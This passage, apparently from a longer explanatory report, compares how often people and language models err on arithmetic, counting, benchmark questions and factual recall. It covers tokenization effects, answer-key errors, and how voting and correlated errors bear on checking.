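Misalignment seems to depend on how a model's tokens group the digits. GPT-5 splits a long number into groups of three from the left, with any leftover digits in a shorter group at the end, so 12345678 becomes 123, 456 and 78. It was significantly more accurate when the number's length was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group. Claude Opus 4.1 appears to group digits in the same way, and its most common shift was three places, the width of a full token. The Gemini models appear to split numbers into single digits, and their most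 common shift was one place. However, the models that use single digits made more misalignment errors overall, so grouping is not simply harmful.

Close carry errors look more like independent accidents. Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of going wrong at each close carry, whatever happened at the others. Its chance of getting a sum with *n* close carries right is then

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9 and 9 add up to 10, so about a fifth of columns in a random sum are close carries. A 75-digit sum has about 15 close carries, and a 20-digit sum has about four. If *p* were 1%, the model would get 86% of 75-digit sums right and 96% of 20-digit sums.

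Bie and colleagues tested this idea on sums with exactly 15 close carries. They set *p* for each model to match its overall error rate and checked how many close carries the model got right before its first error. The formula predicted the results fairly well, and best for Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models. It was less accurate for several other models, which made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry. Accuracy can also fall with length in other ways, and researchers disagree about which formula fits best.

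These errors may not be random even if they are independent within a sum, because a model could still fail at the same place each time it saw a particular sum. Testing this would require giving the model the same sums many times. The link between misalignment and token length, however, suggests at least a systematic tendency, because it makes some lengths predictably harder than others.

The instruction "Write just the answer" restricts only the reply that the user sees. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason before that reply, so their results may fall somewhere between mental arithmetic and work on paper.

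Letting a model run code removed most of the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually wrote a short Python program to do the sum, and its accuracy did not fall as the sums got longer. The remaining errors occurred when the model either did not use the tool or copied the result wrongly. People with calculators make similar errors when they misread the display or don't bother to use the calculator.

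### Counting identical items

Counting, or repeatedly adding one, is about as simple as arithmetic gets. Dai and Fan tested 205 models by showing them a row of identical items, usually the letter "a" separated by commas, and asking how many there were. The models had no tools and had to reply with a single integer. The researchers started with one item and lengthened the row until the model was clearly wrong more often than right.

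A model's *counting capacity* is the row length that best separates its mostly exact answers from its mostly wrong ones. This measure allows for occasional mistakes, whereas a zero-error horizon ends at the first one. In 284 of 296 measurements, the first wrong answer was an isolated slip, and the model counted some longer rows correctly.

The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 352. Newer models were not always better:

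| Model | Capacity without reasoning | Capacity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 158 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |

Dai and Fan warn against reading much into small gaps, since two measurements of the same model can differ by 20% to 30%. That variation is far too small to explain the fall from about 620 for Claude Opus 4.6 to under 160 for Claude Opus 4.7.

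The format of the row also mattered. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. A person applying a general rule for counting would not show such a gap. Still, models that did well with one format usually did well with the others.

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used 224 times as many tokens at the median. They attribute this to the items being identical, so that a model can write "40 so far" but cannot mark which "a" was the fortieth. Reasoning did help when they asked models to follow objects that swapped places, where each swap can be named and found again. It improved the results of 12 of 13 models and raised the median capacity more than fourfold.

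A model's errors are mostly isolated slips at lengths below its capacity, but largely random near the limit. Dai and Fan repeated the test five times on ten models near their limits, and whether a model got a given length right varied between runs about as much as independent draws would. This happened even with a model whose temperature was set to zero, because companies' systems do not always give identical outputs at that setting.

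Some errors become systematic once a model exceeds its capacity. In one test, 32 of the 47 wrong answers Gemini 3.7 Flash gave past that limit were exactly 100 too low. The last digit was usually right, so the model had in some sense kept count but missed a hundred. Other models gave round numbers instead.

Counting objects in pictures has similar limits. *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro could usually count up to about 150 dots exactly, but gave numbers too low beyond that. Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, could count up to about six.

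Dai and Fan did not test people, but they point out that a person with a pencil has no fixed limit on how many letters they can count. The person could cross off each letter and write a total at the end of every line. They would presumably miscount a row of 300 letters occasionally, but would not suddenly lose the ability to count.

### Errors in the answer key

Some apparent model errors are caused by mistakes in the test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from 15 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model appeared to get wrong. They corrected mistakes in the answer key and removed ambiguous or impossible questions.

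Some test questions have wrong answer keys or contradict themselves. One question described 14 bags of cookies and asked how many bags there were, but the answer key listed 2. Another mentioned ten stalls of cows in its first sentence and twenty in the next. In a sample of 300 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, the researchers corrected one answer and removed 26 questions.

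These flaws accounted for a large part of the models' apparent error rate:

| Benchmark | Type of problem | Share of apparent model errors due to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SingleOp | One-step word problems | 90% |
| MultiArith | Arithmetic word problems | 89% |
| SVAMP | Simple word problems | 77% |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 48% |
| MMLU | High-school mathematics | 5% |

When the questions were easier, a larger share of the models' apparent errors tended to be mistakes in the answer key. This is expected, because a model that makes almost no errors will disagree with the key mainly where the key is wrong. Such a benchmark is therefore too imprecise to measure a very low error rate.

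Vendrow and colleagues called the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks and used them to test 24 models available around January 2025. The models worked step by step, either because they were prompted to or because they had been trained to reason. On 150 one-step problems, 19 of the 24 made no errors and the other five made one or two. On the 274 remaining GSM8K problems, 11 models made between one and three errors (0.4% to 1.1%), and the weakest made 19 (6.9%).

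Some of the remaining errors were systematic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, sometimes rounded up answers that were already whole numbers. Asked how many six-seat buses would carry 67 classes of 66 students, it correctly calculated that 4,422 ÷ 6 = 737, but then reasoned that there can't be a fraction of a bus and answered 738. It made this error on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. In the terms used for people, this resembles a mistake more than a slip, because the arithmetic was right but the model misapplied a rule.

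Reviewers also make mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues compared their corrections with another team's on 100 questions that both had reviewed. The two teams disagreed on one, where an expert on the other team had accidentally changed a right answer to a wrong one.

Harder tests have more faulty problems. FrontierMath is a set of research-level problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update on June 12, 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. The 42% figure does not measure how often mathematicians make arithmetic mistakes, but anyone who treated the old answer key as correct would have overstated the models' error rates, perhaps by a lot.

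*LLM Mental Math*, an informal online test, asks models for products ranging from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. *are llms any good at mental math* describes the earlier run, in which models' average accuracy fell from 96% on the easiest product to 0% on the hardest. But the programming language JavaScript had rounded the hardest product, which has 18 digits, in the answer key, so a model that gave the exact answer would have scored zero too.

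### Newer models

After its answer key was corrected in June 2026, *LLM Mental Math* reported that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 multiplications right. Other recent models scored between 10 and 34. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers by the school method takes 81 single-digit products and then a long addition, so almost no one could do it mentally. The test is small, so a model with an error rate of 8% would have about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score. The models may also have reasoned before replying.

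*Beyond Accuracy* (April 2026) found that the leading models it covered got more than half of products right for numbers of up to eight digits. Smaller models' accuracy fell sharply at four digits, and all the models failed at 15. Addition of 15-digit numbers was manageable. The number of single-digit products in long multiplication is the square of the number of digits, so it rises from 64 for 8-digit numbers to 225 for 15-digit numbers.

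None of these arithmetic tests covers the strongest public models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The nearest substitute is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a broader test of easy questions that Google DeepMind published in November. The paper reports how 18 models did on 544 prompts, some in text and some with pictures. The prompts come in families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. In one picture question, the model has to count the coffee mugs that have no steam rising from them.

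The top five models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single attempt, but on average they got all four members of a family right only 85.8% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The drop is roughly what we would expect if errors were scattered across the families, since a model that is right 97% of the time on independent questions gets four in a row right 89% of the time.

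The error rate of these models on written sums is probably lower than 2% to 4%, but how much lower is unknown. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers came from problems with visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text and symbols.

### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison has to give people and models similar help. A model that must answer immediately is like a person doing mental arithmetic, because neither can write down intermediate results. Letting the model reason before it answers is roughly like giving the person pen and paper, and letting it run code is like giving them a calculator. With code or a calculator, both still have to enter the right problem and copy the result correctly.

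The human and model figures are most comparable for mental arithmetic, because GPT-5.2 and the players of the phone game faced some of the same products. Many players would have done better without a time limit, though an adult with unlimited time would probably still get some of the 15,876 products wrong. For written work, Panko's range gives errors per step, whereas the platinum benchmarks count errors per problem, and most of their problems need several steps. If Panko's range applies to school arithmetic, the comparison therefore understates the models' advantage. The table omits counting because there is no human figure to compare with the models' limits.

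| Conditions | People | Language models | Main difference between the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic and answer only | About 7.4% of products from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, estimated from the phone game of Zimmerman and colleagues | GPT-5.2: no errors up to 126 × 126 (Sato). Qwen2.5 models: 1.4% to 45% up to 99 × 99 | Players had a time limit and typed their answers |
| Pen and paper and reasoning mode | 1% to 5% of simple but nontrivial steps (Panko) | 0.4% to 1.1% of grade-school word problems, for 11 of 24 models from around January 2025 (Vendrow and colleagues) | The human rate is per step and the model rate is per problem |
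| Calculator and code | 0.2% to 0.5% of mechanical actions such as typing (Panko) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: occasional errors on sums of up to 100 digits, from skipping the tool or miscopying (Bie and colleagues) | The human rate is per action, and the people were not adding long numbers |

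## Random errors, long tasks and checking

Even a low error rate per step can spoil most long tasks. Someone who fills in 100 spreadsheet cells at the usual error rate has about a 2% chance of getting them all right. Checking can correct many of these errors. In 2025, a language model solved a puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake, because a program asked it for each move several times and took a vote. How well checking works depends on whether errors are *independent*, meaning that one error doesn't change the chance of another.

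### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose a task has *n* steps and each goes wrong with probability *p*, whatever happened at the others. The chance of getting one step right is 1 − *p*. The chances of independent events multiply, so the chance of getting two steps right is (1 − *p*)², and the chance of a flawless run is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A person who gets 3.9% of spreadsheet cells wrong has about a 2% chance (0.961¹⁰⁰) of getting 100 cells in a row right. A model that gets 0.1% of steps wrong has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting 1,000 steps in a row right. When the error rate *p* is small, the chance of making no errors in *n* steps depends almost entirely on *np*, the expected number of errors. This number is one for the model over 1,000 steps and about one for the person over 25 cells, so the person also has about a 37% chance of getting all 25 cells right.

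| Error rate per step | Flawless over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Length with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9% | 67% | 2% | Almost 0% | 17 steps |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Panko combines several studies in which auditors and other inspectors examined 85 spreadsheets in use, often for days, and found errors in 94% of them. This fits the formula but is weak evidence for it, because almost any account of human error would predict at least one mistake in a large spreadsheet.

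The formula assumes that everyone has the same error rate. Suppose half of all people never make an error and the other half get 7.8% of cells wrong. The average is still 3.9%, but about 50% of people would now fill in 100 cells flawlessly, instead of 2%. Differences between people always raise the share of flawless runs above what the average error rate implies. Differences between steps lower it. If 999 steps never go wrong and everyone has a 50% chance of failing the last one, only half of runs succeed, although the average error rate of 0.05% implies 61%.

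### Errors that build up

A language model's errors may also share a cause. In *A model of errors in transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) suggest that the cause is *attention*, the part of the computation that sets how much each earlier token affects the next one. At each step of adding two long numbers, a model needs only one digit from each number and a carry. But it also gives some weight to irrelevant digits, and longer numbers have more of them.

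Their argument has four steps:

1. Imagine an ideal model that always does the task correctly. The real model behaves like a copy of it with slightly wrong parameters.
2. Before writing a token, each model computes a list of numbers, called a vector, and picks the token that best matches it. The real model's vector differs a little from the ideal one.
3. If the difference is below some threshold, the best match is still the right token and the error disappears. Above the threshold, the model writes a wrong token.
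4. The same wrong parameters apply to every token, so their effects can add up. The typical size of the largest difference in a run therefore grows in proportion to the length of the task, *c*.

If the difference can point in *q* independent directions and follows a normal distribution in each, the chance of a flawless answer is

accuracy = Pr( χ²(*q*) < *q* / (*r c*²) ),

where χ²(*q*) is the sum of the squares of *q* independent standard normal variables. The parameter *r* is a noise rate per token, which measures how large the errors are compared with the threshold. The parameter *q* is roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. In one task, every correct number lay between −9 and 9, so a model had at most 19 plausible choices. The best-fitting *q* was about 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 for DeepSeek R1 and 14 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

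When *q* is 2, the formula simplifies to 1 − exp(−1/(*r c*²)). The table compares it with independent errors, with both set to give 50% accuracy at a length of 100:

| Length of task | Independent errors | Threshold formula, *q* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 99.998% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Under the threshold formula, accuracy stays close to 100% on short tasks and then drops quickly as tasks get longer. A perfect record on short sums would therefore be weak evidence of accuracy on longer ones.

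Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all in reasoning mode. They used about 200,000 prompts and eight tasks, including reversing lists, adding in decimal and in binary, and multiplying 7,869 by numbers of various lengths. The formula fitted most of the results well but failed outright for Gemini 2.5 Pro on plain addition. They suspected that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula did fit when they made the model follow a fixed procedure digit by digit.

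The good fit is stronger evidence for the shape of the curve than for Raju and Netrapalli's explanation of it. A version of their model in which errors accumulate more slowly, as uncorrelated errors would, fitted about equally well. They preferred the version with faster accumulation because its values of *q* were easier to interpret.

Raju and Netrapalli reject (1 − *p*)ⁿ because it did not fit their data well and because the model's parameters stay fixed throughout an answer, so a misreading of an early token can keep causing errors later. Yet Bie and colleagues found that the formula fitted carry errors in long addition fairly well. The two findings are compatible because Bie and colleagues looked at where the first error occurred in sums with the same number of close carries, while Raju and Netrapalli compared tasks of different lengths. If *p* rises as numbers get longer, errors can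 be independent within each sum while accuracy still starts flat and then drops.

### How people catch errors

People notice some of their own slips as they make them. Panko describes a 1984 study in which Carl Martin Allwood watched people solve statistics problems. They sometimes suspected that something was wrong, but only some of these suspicions led to a correction, and they made many errors without suspecting anything. They also paused now and then to check recent work for no particular reason, and these checks caught many of the errors they had not suspected.

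Finding an error is much harder than avoiding one. People get 95% to 99% of simple steps right, but they catch a far smaller share of the errors already on the page:

| Material | Who checked it | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Simple spelling errors | Proofreaders | 81% |
| More complex spelling errors | Proofreaders | 66% |
| Program code | One inspector | 20% to 40% |
| Program code | A team | 60% to 80% |
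| Spreadsheets | One inspector | 63% |
| Spreadsheets | A team of three | 83% |

Even so, checking greatly improves the chance that a result has no errors. If one inspector removes 63% of the errors from a spreadsheet, the error rate falls from 3.9% to 1.4% of cells, and the chance that 100 cells are all correct rises from 2% to 23%. A team of three that removes 83% of the errors raises that chance to 51%. These figures assume that inspectors add no errors of their own and are as likely to miss one error as another.

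Some errors are much harder to find than others. Panko cites an experiment in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Fewer than 10% of them found each of the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. If three people each missed 37% of errors independently, together they would catch 95%. Teams actually caught 83%, which suggests that people tend to overlook the same errors, perhaps because those errors are harder to find. Some of the gap could also come from how the teams worked together.

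### How models catch errors

A model in a reasoning mode can reread its own working. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found that larger reasoning budgets made models more accurate on difficult science questions. They think the models probably used the extra text to correct errors, but did not test this directly.

A long reply can also be a sign of error. A model may get stuck, repeating a step without resolving it. In the million-move puzzle, the model was wrong about 10% of the time when its reply exceeded roughly 700 tokens, compared with about 0.1% for shorter replies.

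**Voting.** Another method is to ask for the same step several times and take a vote. If a model gets a step wrong with probability *p* = 0.1%, independently each time, a majority of three answers is wrong with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.000003.

The error rate per step falls from 1,000 in a million to about 3 in a million, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error rises from 37% to 99.7%. Any two wrong answers count as a failure in these figures, but if the wrong answers differ, the vote may be a tie and the model can try again.

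In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used a stricter vote on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. At an error rate of 0.1% per move, even a majority vote of three would give only about a 4% chance of getting every move right.

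Their program kept asking for a move until one answer was ahead of every other by *k* votes. Suppose only one wrong answer competes with the right one, and the model gives it with probability *p*. For every sequence of votes in which the wrong answer wins, there is a mirror image in which the right answer wins. The winner has *k* more votes than the loser, so the wrong sequence is less likely than its mirror image by a factor of (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ. The chance that the wrong answer wins is therefore

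*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

If *p* is 0.1%, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing the whole puzzle without error, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three and used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without a reasoning mode. Every move in the run was correct.

The program also made each step very easy. Each step used a fresh call to the model, which received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return only the next move and the new position. The program discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format. The result therefore shows how reliably a model can carry out a known method, and it may not extend to problems where nobody can supply the method or divide the work into such small steps.

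### Why shared errors defeat a vote

Voting helps much less if the model tends to repeat its errors. Suppose the error rate is still 0.1%, but a tenth of the errors are on steps that the model always gets wrong. Voting can't fix those steps, which make up 100 in a million. A majority of three then has an error rate of about 102 in a million instead of 3, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is 90% instead of 99.7%.

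Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a general formula for two checkers judging false statements. If they wrongly accept such statements at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept the same false statement is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ).

With independent errors, ρ is zero and only the first term remains. Checkers with error rates of 10% and 5% would then both be wrong 0.5% of the time. If the better checker erred only where the other did too, both would be wrong 5% of the time, and the weaker checker would catch none of the better one's errors. A small correlation matters more when errors are rarer. For two checkers with error rates of 0.1%, a correlation of 0.1 makes a joint error about 100 times as likely as with independent errors.

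*Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) shows that, for questions with two possible answers, asking each one twice can be enough to find out whether a vote will help. If a model is right more than half the time, a vote of three is certain to improve its accuracy when pairs of answers with exactly one right are more than twice as common as pairs with both wrong. The imaginary System A, with its random 5% error rate, easily meets this condition, since 9.5% of its pairs have one right answer and 0.25% have none. System B, which always fails the same five questions, has no pairs with exactly one right answer.

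### Repeated runs of one model

Before their main run, Meyerson and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1 mini repeated its errors by giving it the same 10,000 moves twice. It never got the same move wrong twice. But at an error rate of around 0.1%, each run would contain only about ten errors, so this test could easily miss a modest tendency to repeat them. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, especially before the program discarded suspicious replies. One move took 18 rounds of voting for no apparent reason.

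On harder questions, models repeat their errors much more. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports tests of GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Several people ran the tests separately, and on 28% of the questions the model confidently settled on a wrong answer in every person's tests. A few of these questions may have had faulty answer keys. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B had to plan sequences of tool calls. When a wrong plan won the vote in one run, it won again in another run in 24 of 25 cases. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), four models read legal documents, and taking a vote of three identical calls changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point in either direction.

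Hägele and colleagues measured how much of a model's error is consistent. They asked each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much its answers vary around that average. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, System A has a squared bias of 0.05² = 0.0025 and a variance of 0.0475 on each question, so 95% of its error is variance. All of System B's error is bias. Averaging *E* answers divides the variance by *E* and leaves the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with up to 32 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini.

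They found that variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models reasoned for longer. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became rarer but more consistent, while variance's share of the error on the hardest questions stayed level or rose. If this holds for elementary questions in general, a strong model is likely to repeat its few remaining errors, so voting will fix few of them.

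Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, sampling eight answers per problem. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. Hägele and colleagues found a seemingly opposite effect, but they compared longer reasoning with shorter, so both effects could be real. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems that Althoubi's models got wrong more than half the time, from 37% to 14% on average, so it left fewer errors for a vote to fix, though the remaining errors were more alike.

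### Different models and different people

Asking a different model helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong options would match 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others.

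Shared errors limit the accuracy of a vote among models. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 competition mathematics problems, and every model got the same 17 (5.2%) wrong. A vote can only choose an answer that some model gave, so no vote among these models could score above 94.8%. Errors in the answer key could account for some of the 17.

A majority vote among models may be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

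Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions such a panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges would have been unanimously wrong in about 0.02% of such cases.

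Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but had little effect on how often two models accepted the same false statement. That rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' internal activity and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

People may share fewer errors than models do. Kohli estimated that panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same kind of task, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. However, Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so an error that most people shared would have counted as correct. Kohli also drew the panels at random from pooled answers instead of following particular people.

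The task was also about language, and people's arithmetic errors may be more alike. Two people who get 7 × 8 wrong could easily both say 54, as Byers and two other public figures did.

### Checking by a different method

A check is less likely to repeat an error if it uses a different method. One old way to check multiplication is *casting out nines*, in which you add up the digits of each factor and keep adding until one digit remains. The digits of 127 and of 82 both add up to 10, and then to 1, so the digits of the product must reduce to 1 × 1 = 1. GPT-5.2's answer of 10,314 reduces to 9, so it must be wrong, while the correct 10,414 reduces to 1. The same check also rules out 54 as the answer to 7 × 8.

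Casting out nines misses any error that is a multiple of nine, such as the error from swapping two digits. It would catch most of the errors of 10, 20 or 30 that Qwen2.5 models make in multiplication, but not an error of 90.

Gorbett and colleagues tested a similar idea by pairing statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" with their opposites, in this case that sixty-one is smaller. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one, so the check can detect this error without an answer key. It cannot detect the error when a model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because those answers are consistent.

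## Well-known facts that people and models fail to recall

A person who forgets 7 × 8 can add up seven eights. No such method exists for the capital of Australia, so someone who fails to recall it can only guess or decline to answer. Wrong answers to factual questions have three main causes. The person may never have learned the fact, may have learned it but be unable to retrieve it, or may have retrieved it and then reported something else. People who learned a falsehood, such as that Sydney is the capital, belong with those who never learned the fact. (Questions with a false premise are a separate problem, because they can mislead people who do retrieve the right fact.)

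In some polls, insincere answers account for nearly all the apparent errors about very well-known facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that most errors the strongest models of 2025 made about facts from Wikipedia were failures to recall facts the models had stored.

### Words and names that people can't retrieve

A *tip-of-the-tongue state* is the feeling of knowing a word while being unable to say it. Brown and McNeill (1966), in *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon*, produced the state by reading definitions of 49 uncommon words to 56 students. One of the words was "sextant", an instrument that sailors use to measure the height of the sun and stars. The students reported 360 tip-of-the-tongue states in 2,744 attempts, or about 13%. When they guessed the word's first letter, they were right 57% of the time, and some thought of similar-sounding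 words, such as "secant" for "sextant". Students who had never learned the words would be very unlikely to do this well.

The tip-of-the-tongue state is much rarer in ordinary speech. Young adults who keep diaries of these failures typically record about one a week, and older people record more. Mehl and colleagues estimated in *Are Women Really More Talkative Than Men?* (2007) that students speak about 16,000 words a day, which would make one failure a week about one in every 110,000 words. The laboratory rate is thousands of times higher because Brown and McNeill chose words that people seldom use.

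Barry, Ferrer and colleagues (2025), in *Mnemonic factors associated with the tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, showed 80 adults pictures of famous people and places. Participants reported whether they knew each name, had it on the tip of the tongue, found the image familiar, or did not know the name. Names learned later in life or retrieved less often were more likely to be on the tip of the tongue.

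*Phonological Interlopers Tend to Repeat When Tip-of-the-Tongue States Repeat* reports that tip-of-the-tongue states tend to recur for the same word. One proposed explanation is that a person who struggles for a word partly learns the failed search and repeats it next time. An examiner who simply asks the same question twice can therefore mistake a lapse for a gap in knowledge.

People also sometimes call someone by the wrong name even though they know the right one. Deffler, Fox and colleagues (2016) surveyed more than 1,700 people about being called by someone else's name in *All My Children*. Parents who got a child's name wrong usually used the name of another family member, sometimes the dog's, while people who got a friend's name wrong usually used another friend's. Names that sounded alike were easier to confuse. Wrong answers to multiplication problems similarly tend to be products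 from elsewhere in the times table.

### What counts as a well-known fact

Psychologists who need questions of known difficulty often use the 300 that Nelson and Narens published in 1980, along with the share of students who could answer each one. Tauber, Dunlosky and colleagues (2013) put the questions to 671 students at two American universities and found that some had become much harder. Most students in 1980 could name Tonto, the Lone Ranger's companion, but few could in 2012. *A database of general knowledge question performance in older adults*, which used a subset of the questions, reports a correlation of only 0.54 between their order of difficulty in the two studies.

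Some questions have become obsolete. *General knowledge norms*, a German update, mentions one about the capital of Czechoslovakia, a country that no longer exists. What people know also depends on where they live, as Duñabeitia, Griffin and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Spanish General Knowledge Norms*, because schools in each country teach its own history and civics. An error rate on "well-known" facts therefore needs to be reported with a date and a country.

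Almost every student knows what a dried grape is called, but even the easiest questions in such sets tend to get a few percent of wrong or missing answers. This is similar to the fitted error rates for the easiest products in the phone game. Adults in general do much worse on some facts that most schools teach. The U.S. National Science Board's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2014* reports that only 74% of American adults answered correctly in 2012 when asked whether the Earth goes around the Sun or the Sun goes around the Earth. A random guess would be right half the time, so some of the 74% may have guessed.

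A recall test cannot distinguish a fact someone has forgotten from one they never learned, but a recognition test can help. For *Fifty Years of Memory for Names and Faces*, Bahrick, Bahrick and Wittlinger (1975) tested 392 Americans at various times after they left high school. Three decades later, people could still pick out about 90% of their classmates' faces from among strangers, but could name far fewer.

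Researchers use the same idea to check tip-of-the-tongue reports. In *Higher physical fitness levels are associated with less language decline*, participants who got stuck on the word for a young goose had to choose between "gosling", "cygnet", "leveret" and "gelding". Guessing inflates such scores. If a share *k* of people recognize the answer and everyone else picks one of four options at random, the share who get it right is

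*k* + (1 − *k*)/4.

A score of 85% would then mean that 80% of people recognized the answer.

### Careless and insincere answers

In April 2013, the American firm Public Policy Polling asked voters whether shape-shifting reptilian people control the world, and 4% said yes. In *Lizardman's Constant Is 4%* (2013), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander doubted that so many people believed it, and suggested that some had misheard, pressed the wrong key or answered as a joke. The same firm had found that 5% of people who voted for Barack Obama said he was the Antichrist. So when a few percent of people in a poll answer a question about a well-known fact wrongly, all of them may still know the fact.

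Suppose a share *c* of respondents answer carelessly, and a careless answer is wrong with probability *w*. If the true error rate among everyone else is *e*, the poll will find an error rate of

(1 − *c*)*e* + *cw*.

The table assumes that 4% of respondents are careless and choose at random between two answers.

| True error rate | Error rate in the poll | Share of errors from careless respondents |
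|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 68% |
| 20% | 21.2% | 9% |

Careless answers barely change the estimated error rate for a fact that a fifth of people get wrong, but they make the rate look 21 times as high as it is for a fact that one person in a thousand gets wrong. A larger sample doesn't correct this, because the share of careless respondents stays the same.

The problem is worse in opt-in polls, which recruit volunteers online and often pay them small rewards. *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (Pew Research Center, 2024) described an experiment in which 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they had a license to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share is practically zero. Many of these respondents seem to say yes to any question, so their errors don't cancel out.

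Pew also re-examined a widely reported opt-in poll from December 2023, in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew put the same statement to its own panel, which it recruits by mail from randomly chosen addresses, and 3% of those under 30 agreed. If the panel's figure is right, the first poll's method accounts for about 17 of the 20 percentage points. Even the 3% may be too high, since it is within the range that Alexander attributes to mistakes and jokes.

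Faulty answer keys distort tests of language models in a similar way.

### Error rates on factual benchmarks

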